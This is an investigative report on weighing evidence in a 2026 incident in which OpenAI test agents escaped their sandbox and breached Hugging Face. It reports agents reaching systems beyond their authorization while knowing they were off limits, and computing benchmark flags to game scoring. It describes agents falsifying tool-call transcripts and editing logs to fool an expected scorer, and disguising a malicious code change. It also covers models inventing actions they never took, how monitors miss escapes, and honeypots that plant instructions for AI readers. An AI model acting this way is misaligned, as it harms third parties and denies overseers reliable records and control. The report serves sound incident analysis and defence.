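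The researchers updated the paper within months, after Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task. The paper compares this result with 56% for Opus 4.5, but that figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Mythos Preview needed only one success in five attempts to solve a task. The new models also had up to 40 times the budget. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, which means it succeeded in about 84% of its attempts if it made the full 90. In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, so none of them shows that the model was unable to escape.

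Even an exact match doesn't show how the agent got out. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes. One model guessed a default password for the virtual machine and logged in over the network. Another logged in with a default key that anyone can find online. The other two routes used kernel flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones the tasks were meant to test. In one of these cases, Opus 4.5 chose an older flaw even though it had the files for the intended attack. The researchers closed these routes and began reading the transcripts of successful runs to see how the agent had escaped.

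In all four cases the model had obtained data from outside the container. But anyone who relied on the flag alone would have blamed the wrong weakness, and fixing that weakness would have left the actual escape route open. In the two login cases, the isolation between the container and the kernel had not failed.

A correct flag can also be much weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's agents were supposed to capture flags in ExploitGym by breaking into target programs. METR found that within hours of setting up their July message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. One agent checked the method against a flag it had extracted from its own target. From then on, a correct flag no longer proved a break-in. A benchmark can avoid this by generating a new random flag for every run and keeping it out of everything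 the agent can read.

### The Hugging Face intrusion seen from both ends

Nobody had planted a flag at Hugging Face. But the agents collected the company's real credentials, and these ended up serving the same purpose.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. It says agents first wrote a file to the Artifactory server on 20 April. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board, as well as internet access that broke the rules. A security alert on 27 June, the day after agents took over the server, led to a brief investigation. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic overloaded the server, responders found an unauthorised account and programs that the agents had installed. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

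The agents were online again the next day. On 11 July they published a dataset on Hugging Face that made one of the company's servers expose its configuration, including passwords. About eleven and a half hours later they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. They continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a weekend attack by an autonomous agent and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

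At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual use of identities that belonged to Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had stored stolen material and attack files in this account. The files that OpenAI preserved from it included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that its investigation and Hugging Face's concerned the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

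Each of the three matches could have another explanation. The password for the storage account had leaked in a public archive, so a second intruder might have used it. Some Hugging Face users' credentials had also leaked, and OpenAI did not say whether the two that matched were among them. Someone outside OpenAI might conceivably have learned the server's name. But it is very unlikely that all three would turn up in both investigations unless both were looking at the same agents.

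The matches are also independent evidence. The disclosure of 16 July did not mention the server's name or the storage account, or identify any credentials, so OpenAI could not have used it to produce matching findings. Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them.

Hugging Face's later account of how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox relies on OpenAI's, so the agreement between the two companies doesn't independently confirm it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. That summary refers to OpenAI's own blog post for the escape. Hugging Face's logs show where the agents arrived and what they did there, but they can't show which barrier failed at OpenAI.

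Many of the actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction come from logs that the agents could have changed. The agents had attacked from a customer's container on Modal, where they had root access, and Hugging Face retrieved the logs from that container while it was fighting off the attack. It compared them with records from its own servers, which makes the account of the intrusion itself much more reliable, but it could hardly do the same for actions that never touched its systems. OpenAI's records need checking too, since METR found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts.

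### What the software maker confirmed

JFrog, which makes Artifactory, could check part of OpenAI's account by testing whether its software had the flaws OpenAI reported. OpenAI says the two companies worked together to reproduce the flaws and validate the fixes. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog calls the report a genuine zero-day, a flaw its maker had not known about, and says it developed, validated and released a fix. The post doesn't mention reproducing the flaws, though validating a fix is difficult without doing so.

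JFrog's admission is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to deny that its product was at fault. It also had a reason to advertise how fast it responded, which it does repeatedly in the post. JFrog confirmed that there was a way through its software, but establishing whether agents used it on a particular night requires OpenAI's logs.

At first it was unclear which flaws were involved. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight entries credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the repaired version. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had confirmed that the published flaws were the ones the agents used, and that OpenAI had mentioned one flaw and JFrog several. OpenAI's August report cleared up much of this. It describes separate flaws behind the takeover in June, the internet access in July,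 the poisoned image cache and a second takeover of the server on 13 July, and gives a public reference number for the flaw in the image cache.

JFrog also wrote that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. The June flaw was closed by the time the server came back on 6 July, but two days later the agents got online again by another route. A patch date shows when one known hole closed, but the escapes may have continued well after that.

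### Reconciling the dates and counts

Depending on the account, the incident began on 8, 9 or 11 July. Each date marks a different event.

| Start (UTC) | What happened then | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | agents reached the internet for the first time after the server was rebuilt | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | the first action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |
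| 11 July, 04:38 | a Hugging Face server first returned secret data | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's record ends at 14:14 on 13 July. Counting from 9 July gives the four and a half days reported in some accounts. Counting from 11 July gives about two days and ten hours, which fits the "two and a half days inside our infrastructure" in a passage from Hugging Face's timeline. skybrian posted that passage on a discussion site, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. An even earlier start is possible, because agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack.

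The two companies' timelines still disagree about when agents began running commands in the Modal customer's container. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, agents were running commands as root from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first commands to 08:30 and the first confirmed root access to 11:34. The two times for root access are about seven and a half hours apart, close to the seven-hour difference between California time and UTC in July, so a conversion error is worth checking for. An error throughout the timeline is unlikely, because the companies' times for the takeover of Hugging Face's clusters late on 11 July are only about an hour apart. The container's clock or logs may have been wrong, or OpenAI's records may lack the earliest activity.

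Hugging Face's and METR's counts differ because they measured different things. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, mostly individual commands, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. METR took its totals from the agents' message board, so it counted only the 1,200 agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Dividing the 17,600 actions by the 700 agents that joined the attack would give a meaningless average, because the two records cover different activity.

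Not all of the 17,600 actions targeted Hugging Face's systems. According to noze's daily totals, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before secrets were taken from any Hugging Face server. That leaves at most about 12,700 for the intrusion. Hugging Face refers to "the agent", while METR counts hundreds of agents. From outside, many agents working through one container can look like a single intruder. METR could tell them apart using OpenAI's separate transcripts.

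None of these totals is complete. Hugging Face counted only what it could recover, and METR says its data missed a small part of the activity. Both used AI systems to sort through more material than people could read, and METR says the ones it used were often unreliable. The round numbers are accurate enough to show the scale of the attack, but a difference of a few hundred actions between two accounts would mean very little.

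### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

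The agents ran their own code on the server for the first time on 29 June, having had administrator access since the previous evening. OpenAI did not find the full extent of the compromise until 5 July, after the server had broken down under the load of the agents' requests. Finding it might have taken longer if the agents had made fewer requests.

Agents had been getting online through Artifactory since late May, and one team at OpenAI had noticed. The sensor had worked and the responders had understood a good part of what they saw, but they had misjudged how serious it was. If a journalist had asked on 30 June whether any agent had escaped, OpenAI could have answered honestly that it had investigated an alert and decided that no further action was necessary, and most people would have taken this to mean no.

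At Hugging Face, too, several security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody combined their signals in time, according to noze. OpenAI had no alert during the attack that connected its agents with Hugging Face, and when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, it still thought it might be one of the victims.

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against an escape when the monitoring is more likely to catch one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent escaped, and that there are no false alarms. If the monitoring would catch half of all escapes, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 11%. If it would catch 95% of them, the chance falls to about 1%. Relying on the second figure requires evidence that the monitoring works, which an operator can get by staging boundary crossings and counting how many are reported to a person who can stop the run.

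Some negative findings are much stronger than others. Hugging Face concluded from its network records that nobody had copied an internal database in bulk. A transfer that large is hard to hide from a complete record of traffic, so its absence is strong evidence. OpenAI said it found no sign of any workload running the poisoned image, but that finding is only as reliable as its records of which images its machines loaded.

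OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, and testing a monitor on a known incident is useful. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so success here is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of escape.

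## How far the agent's own record can be trusted

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning relies on text that the agent wrote. OpenAI's response to the July attack includes more of this monitoring. Much of what the public knows about the attack also comes from text the agents wrote, because METR reconstructed their behaviour mainly from their transcripts and messages to one another. But language models sometimes describe actions they never took, and in July some of OpenAI's agents also changed what their transcripts showed.

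### Three records of one action

Suppose an agent writes that it uploaded a file to a server on the internet. The harness may have logged a tool call to send the file and the reply. The server may have its own log of the upload.

The agent's statement is the least reliable of these records, because a model can write anything, whether or not it is true. The harness log is better, because a separate program writes it and the agent can act only through that program. But the log contains only what the harness sent to the sandbox and what the sandbox returned, so if something inside the sandbox returns a false reply, the harness records that reply. The server's log is better still, because it records the file's arrival and neither the agent nor the sandbox writes the log.

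This ranking applies to evidence of what happened. The server's log is nearly useless for working out why it happened, and the agent's own text may be the only evidence of that.

The ranking also assumes that the agent can't alter the better record. In July, agents found logs of their own actions inside their containers, and many edited them. According to METR, the edits didn't affect the transcripts it read, because a different mechanism recorded those. Some agents had worked this out, and one described the local log in its reasoning as "Not source of truth". To judge a log, an investigator needs to know which machine wrote it and whether the agent ever controlled that machine.

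### Actions that models invent

In 2025, users of OpenAI's model o3 noticed that it claimed to have done things it could not have done. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, quotes a user who was looking for a place to get oatmeal. o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details it had invented. When another user asked for the sources of a statistic about scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. The research group Transluce recorded o3 claiming to have a laptop. A model that claims to have used its own laptop is in effect claiming to have acted outside its sandbox.

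Such claims could be lies, since o3 might conceivably have gained something if a user had believed in the phone calls or the laptop. But a model that learned from human writing may also just fill in what a human would have done. Whatever the explanation, the phone calls didn't happen. One user reported that o3 "came clean" about some invented details when questioned, but a retraction is also just text the model generated, so it proves no more than the original claim did.

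On SandboxEscapeBench, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have escaped in most of its failed runs. Anyone who read only its final answers would have counted those runs as escapes.

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls steps that an agent claims to have completed but never performed "execution hallucinations". *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In an "action hallucination", the agent claims an action that doesn't appear in the record of the run, so an investigator can catch it by reading the transcript. In a "state hallucination", the agent describes something that doesn't exist, such as a file it says it created, so the investigator has to look for the file.

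A false report can also follow a real tool call. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent checking a factory's quality records. It invented a plausible identifier for one workstation, and the database returned no rows. The agent took the empty result to mean that the station had no recorded failures and reported excellent quality. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. An agent that searches logs for signs of an escape could give a false all-clear in the same way.

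A logged call also doesn't prove that a command ran. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents, most of which had failed, and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls. The harness rejected slightly more than half of these calls outright, and the rest failed when they ran.

An investigator can check each action the agent claims by looking for a matching tool call and for evidence of the action's effect that the agent could not have tampered with.

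| Matching tool call? | Effect outside? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model invented the action |
| Yes | No | The attempt failed, or the transcript shows a false result |
| No | Yes | The transcript has a gap, a program that the agent started earlier did it, or somebody else did |
| Yes | Yes | The action probably happened as claimed |

For a matching call to be real, the agent must have actually called the tool. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which sets out a method for evaluating agents, warns about code that prints a description of what a tool should do without calling it. The agent's description of the result needs checking too. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent may not have checked the mailbox, the mailbox may not have returned three emails, or the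 emails may not have been about a deadline.

In one case METR examined, a message appeared on the agents' board about three and a half hours after its apparent author's transcript ended. A background program had posted it, and METR found the much earlier tool call that had started the program. An investigator who searched only the minutes before the message would have found no call that explained it and might have suspected someone else.

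### Transcripts that showed the wrong command

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. At least 96 of them, roughly 7%, contain tool calls for which the transcript doesn't show what really ran or what it returned. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word returned a different one. In another, a command should have created a file, but no file appeared.

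The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining a flag in a forbidden way. OpenAI used no such scorer. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The share was about half under looser criteria that also covered some other tampering with the scorer. Where METR found reasoning about falsified transcripts, the agents meant to fool the scorer and not people, but a false entry misleads a human reader just as well.

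The agents' preparations for falsifying the record were still visible in their transcripts, so a careful reader could tell where the record became unreliable, though not always what had run after that point. METR also found no case before 14 July of an agent rewriting an earlier entry in the transcripts METR was given.

The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI system METR used to search for altered calls missed some that METR already knew of, including one by the agent that founded the message board. METR also concedes that a good enough falsification might leave no trace. It considers this unlikely, because an undetectable falsification would be far more sophisticated than the crude tests it saw, and it would have expected to see some cases in between. That is a fair argument, but the agents improved their technique considerably in two days, so the intermediate stages might have been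 brief.

Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI said the tampering did not affect the records its evaluation systems reviewed. This is consistent with METR's finding of altered calls in transcripts that no automated scorer was due to read. OpenAI also reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but didn't answer when asked whether that meant there had been some.

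Container resets left gaps in the agents' transcripts that had nothing to do with deception. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent read its own messages and noted that it did not remember sending them. After a reset, an agent could honestly deny an action, and its transcript would support the denial. METR estimates that resets removed the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also end too early, and METR doesn't know how many.

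Agents have also produced false records in other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report, from May 2026, on agents from several large developers. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, the agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

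### How METR tested its data

METR's first problem was having too few transcripts. In early August it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

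OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched for every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board's address, which is a better method because it doesn't require knowing in advance what an attack looks like. METR learned that agents had falsified tool calls only while working with this larger set.

METR drew another 100 messages and had AI agents search for the action that created each one. They found the action for 93 messages and only the likely author for six, and they could not trace the remaining one. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to have counted one message twice.) METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

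A sample of 100 is large enough to rule out another gap like the first one. If the new set had held only 30% of the activity, finding 93 actions would have been practically impossible. But the sample is too small to give very precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 runs from 86% to 97%. One untraced message is compatible with a missing share of up to about 5%, so "well over 95%" is slightly more than the sample alone can show. A sample this size can also miss rare events. If one message in a thousand revealed something much worse, there would be a 90% chance that the sample included none of them.

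The sample also came entirely from the board, so it excluded any agent that posted nothing there. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, a figure METR finds plausible but did not check carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July.

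Tracing a message shows that the investigators have its author's transcript, but it doesn't show that the rest of the transcript is accurate. The nearly complete set of transcripts included 96 altered ones.

METR also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. It looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance from the date on a website's reply, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, with 99.8% of predictions within five minutes of the true time.

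This test can't detect an error shared by all the times in the transcripts, because the hidden times and their neighbours both come from there. To check for such an error, METR needed times from another source, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions. METR had read the times of ten of these actions directly, and its readings were right to within seconds. The other ten actions fell between ones with directly read times, and METR's estimates for them were right to within a few minutes.

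Agreement on all 20 makes a general error, such as a wrong time zone, very unlikely. But METR says times may still be off by several hours in stretches where an agent seldom learned the time. Times accurate to a few minutes are good enough to match an upload with an entry in another company's log, but not to determine which of two agents made a discovery first if both made it within the same minute.

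### What the reasoning shows about knowledge

In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models might not have considered their work cheating. The article drew on Hugging Face's reconstruction, and a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the reconstruction said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR published passages from the agents' chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

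Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own logs that the agents knew they were trespassing, because an agent that knows this can send the same requests as one that doesn't. METR scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts, so its finding shows that such knowledge was common but not that every agent had it. The exact wording matters here too, and some of the passages METR published are paraphrases.

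An agent's reasoning is evidence of what it believed, which may be false. The agents wrote at length about a scorer that would read their transcripts, but no such scorer existed. They also developed confident theories about when their containers would next be reset, but the resets came at other times.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the model's behaviour, and monitorability is the degree to which someone reading it can detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. For example, a chain of thought could omit a great deal and still reveal a plan to break into a server.

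A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and looked at the cases in which a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. But a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas it may need written reasoning to complete a long and difficult task. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025) found that models have trouble hiding their intentions when they need to reason in writing. An intrusion that lasts for days is much more like a long, difficult task than a test question with a hint, which is a reason to take the July transcripts seriously.

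Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer penalises a model for incriminating thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggests this as one reason why agents that aimed to falsify their tool calls showed no sign of aiming to falsify their reasoning. METR searched for falsified reasoning and found none, but the search relied on the same text it was testing. According to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning may disclose less even if nobody trained it to evade a monitor.

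A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning an investigator can read. Some researchers are building models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers what developers disclose about this. Outsiders can't judge how useful a model's chain of thought is as evidence without such information about its training and architecture.

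At present, incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. If an agent writes that a system is off limits and then breaks into it, it is hard to argue that the agent didn't know. If its reasoning never mentions the limits, the agent may not have known about them, or it may have known and not written it down.

### AI systems as log analysts

Many of the July transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study them. The team had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the investigation would not have been feasible in that time without them.

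The analysis agents made mistakes that a competent person would probably have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also too readily adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

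One case shows how this could distort a report. An agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacking agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

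GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis, but says it can't rule this out. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk that the analyst sympathises with models like itself, but not the risk of ordinary errors.

Investigators can check a positive finding from an AI analyst by reading the entry it cites. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten hits were real. Investigators can't check a negative finding this way because there is no entry to read. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and its report would not have mentioned them if METR had stopped there. Investigators can roughly estimate how much a search misses by including transcripts with known cases and counting how many it finds.

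Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave it access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

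Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days and separated real damage from decoy activity, but its disclosure gives no error rate. The company's analysts worked from a log of actions, not the attackers' reasoning, so there was less persuasive text to mislead them. Still, the decoys show that a list of commands can also mislead. Safety filters could add another error if they block only some parts of a log. The missing parts would probably be the most aggressive, so the timeline would make the attack look milder than it was.

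## Telling a model's actions from a human intruder's

Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the July attack before it knew that a laboratory's test had caused it. An accurate timeline shows what an intruder did and when, but not whether the intruder was a person, a person's software or a model that nobody had asked to attack anything. Security investigators use the term "attribution" for working out which it was.

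*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2015), which deals mainly with states that hack one another, separates a tactical question (how the attack worked), an operational one (what sort of attacker and plan lay behind it) and a strategic one (who was responsible, and why). It also treats attribution as a matter of degree, which depends on the investigators' time and resources and on how careful the attacker was. With AI agents, an investigator can often answer the tactical question and much of the operational one while knowing nothing about the strategic one. This is because the agent leaves plenty of technical traces at the target, but any request that set it to work is on somebody else's computer.

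### Six explanations for the same intrusion

Suppose a company finds that an intruder has taken files from its servers, and it suspects an AI laboratory's agent. At least six explanations are worth checking. Each would leave different evidence, though often the differences would appear only in the records of whoever ran the agent.

| Explanation | What the target would see | What the laboratory's records would hold |
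|---|---|---|
| A person working by hand | few actions at once, with breaks for thought and sleep | no tool calls that match the intrusion |
| A person directing an AI | machine speed, perhaps with waits while the person decides | a prompt that asks for the attack, if the person used the laboratory's model |
| An insider using the laboratory's systems | either of the above, coming from the laboratory's machines | a staff login, a run that nobody scheduled, or a gap in the logs |
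| An outsider steering the agent through planted text | the same as an agent acting unasked | the planted text in a tool result, shortly before the agent changed course |
| A software fault | repeated requests that take no account of the replies | the same traffic when engineers replay the run without the model |
| A model acting unasked | machine speed and changing tactics, often with traces of some other task | matching tool calls, and no request for the act in anything the agent read |

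An incident can involve both a fault and a model's choice. Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, over an internet connection that was open by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the model's instructions included the internal addresses where it should look for the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it attacked the real company's domain. The faulty set-up explains why the model could reach the real company. If all the runs shared that set-up, though, it can't explain why the model attacked in only a few, so an investigator has to look at what the model wrote in those runs.

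Planted text is easy to miss because people and agents may see different versions of the same page. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a type of attack that exploits the difference between what a person sees on a page and what software extracts from it. An investigator who opens the page in a browser may therefore find nothing wrong. The harness's copy of the text the agent received is much better evidence than the live page, and it remains available if somebody later edits the page.

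The insider explanation is the hardest to rule out, because an insider may be able to edit the records that would expose them and can conveniently blame the model. Logs held by a cloud provider or a separate team help, because the insider would have to alter those too. A large volume of transcripts also helps, because one employee could plausibly fake a single short transcript but could hardly fake the hundreds of long ones that OpenAI's agents produced in July, including their reasoning and replies to one another.

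An account name in a model provider's logs doesn't prove that the account's owner ran the agent. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in which outside attackers, not agents, tried to get into its systems. In one, in March 2026, the attackers stole a key for running public models. Anyone with such a key can run an agent on METR's account, and the provider's logs would then list METR as the customer. An intrusion at an AI evaluator may also be an ordinary one, by people looking for something to use or sell.

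### Signs of automation

Elastic lists the behaviour that made Hugging Face's responders suspect an autonomous program rather than a careful human operator. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds later. It followed strong technical moves with malformed or pointless commands, and took routes that no person would bother with, such as using production servers to work on benchmark exercises. It left encryption keys behind and sent a lot of incoherent input, and its searches included the names of benchmark tasks.

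Speed and volume are the most obvious signs of automation, but also the least specific. When agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, in October 2026, one address on the site received 36,411 requests in three hours, or more than three a second. A person couldn't type that fast, but a simple script could easily send that many requests, and criminals have used such scripts for decades. Parallel attempts are just as ambiguous, because a network of hijacked computers can try thousands of passwords at once without a language model. These signs are evidence against a person working by hand, but they do little to distinguish a model from a human intruder running a script.

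Patterns of failure are more informative. A script repeats its author's mistakes, whereas an agent makes new ones, and it can make them right after a move that only a skilled person would know. Repeating a step that already succeeded is consistent with an agent that has lost the earlier part of its record, or with several agents that can't see one another's work. But human intruders sharing a server also duplicate each other's work, and tired experts make typing errors. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts and advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

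People can also imitate the style of the commands. Before July 2026, a human intruder had little to gain by posing as a runaway test agent. Since then, scattering a few benchmark names through the commands might send investigators to an AI laboratory first and give the intruder a few more days. This would take little effort, so benchmark names are weaker evidence in an intrusion that happened after the press had covered them.

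Benchmark names in a target's logs seem to come closest to revealing an intruder's purpose, but they can mislead. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the intruder accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets, and OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat. But the agents could already calculate the answers. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could get better at fooling it. The logs fitted a theft of answers very well, and the agents' reasoning was needed to correct that explanation.

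All of these signs would look the same if a person had ordered the attack. A human-directed agent may use the same model and harness, so it would work at the same speed and make the same kinds of mistakes. The person's order goes to the harness without passing through the victim's network, so even complete logs from that network can't contain it.

### Decoys that look for language models

The owner of a honeypot can question an intruder as well as record what it does. Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov built a honeypot for Palisade Research in 2024. They ran a server that looked badly protected, planted instructions in its replies that a language model might obey, and timed the responses. An ordinary attack script can't respond sensibly to an instruction its author didn't foresee, and a person can but needs time to read and type. A sensible answer within a second or two is therefore hard to explain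 without a language model.

In its first three months, the honeypot logged about 8.1 million attempts, of which Reworr and Volkov flagged eight as possible AI agents. Volkov told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that he guessed people had launched the confirmed agents as experiments in finding something to hack. He could only guess, because the agents' answers showed that a language model was reading the server's text but not why it was there.

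Palisade Research has kept its *LLM Agent Honeypot* running, and it had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by June 2026. That total is mostly a measure of the automated traffic that any exposed server attracts, not a count of AI attacks. The early ratio of one in a million is too old to use for 2026, when far more agents are online.

A few sites on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, now use the method in their sign-up forms. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes a message whose sender had checked 477 Lemmy sites. Of the 257 that required an application, eight had forms containing an instruction meant for software. The instruction on the largest site's form is for any bot to ignore the rest and answer a sum, so an applicant who replies "48" is probably a language model or a person who pasted the form into one. The sender claims to be an AI agent,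 but the message's wording can't establish that. A person could have written it, or told an agent to write it.

Failing to follow the planted instruction is much weaker evidence than following it. Developers train their models to ignore instructions in the text they read, so a newer agent may notice the planted line and ignore it. An agent may also never see the line if its harness passes it only part of each reply. An applicant who answers "48" may be a person using a chatbot to fill in forms, so the answer is evidence of a language model but poor evidence of an autonomous one.

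### What Hugging Face could tell on 16 July

Hugging Face's first notice shows what a target can establish alone, because the company published it before anyone had told it what was behind the attack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous agent framework had run the attack from end to end, using a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and that the framework appeared to be built on a harness for security research. These conclusions were right or very close, but the company said it did not know which language model was involved.

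The notice wrongly left out the possibility that the attack came from a developer's own test that had got out. It listed only "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one" and said that no usage policy bound the attacker in either case. Both options imply someone who wanted to break into Hugging Face and chose a model to do it. Five days after the notice, OpenAI stated that its own models had broken in during an internal test, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, so nobody had needed a jailbreak, and the weights were not open.

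This was a reasonable mistake in mid-July. A company that finds an intruder in its clusters will normally suspect criminals or spies first, and it did report the attack to law enforcement. The company had little reason to think otherwise, because the traffic came from a Modal customer's container. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left an endpoint exposed where anyone on the internet could run code, so the traffic could have come from practically any attacker.

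Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear whether its analysts had noticed it by 16 July. The name would not have settled the matter, because it would be likely to appear whether the attack came from OpenAI or the same intruder had stolen from OpenAI before attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI still took the second possibility seriously when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July.

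### Which of OpenAI's records closed the gap

Three things were missing from Hugging Face's account: the organisation, the model and the reason. Different records supplied them.

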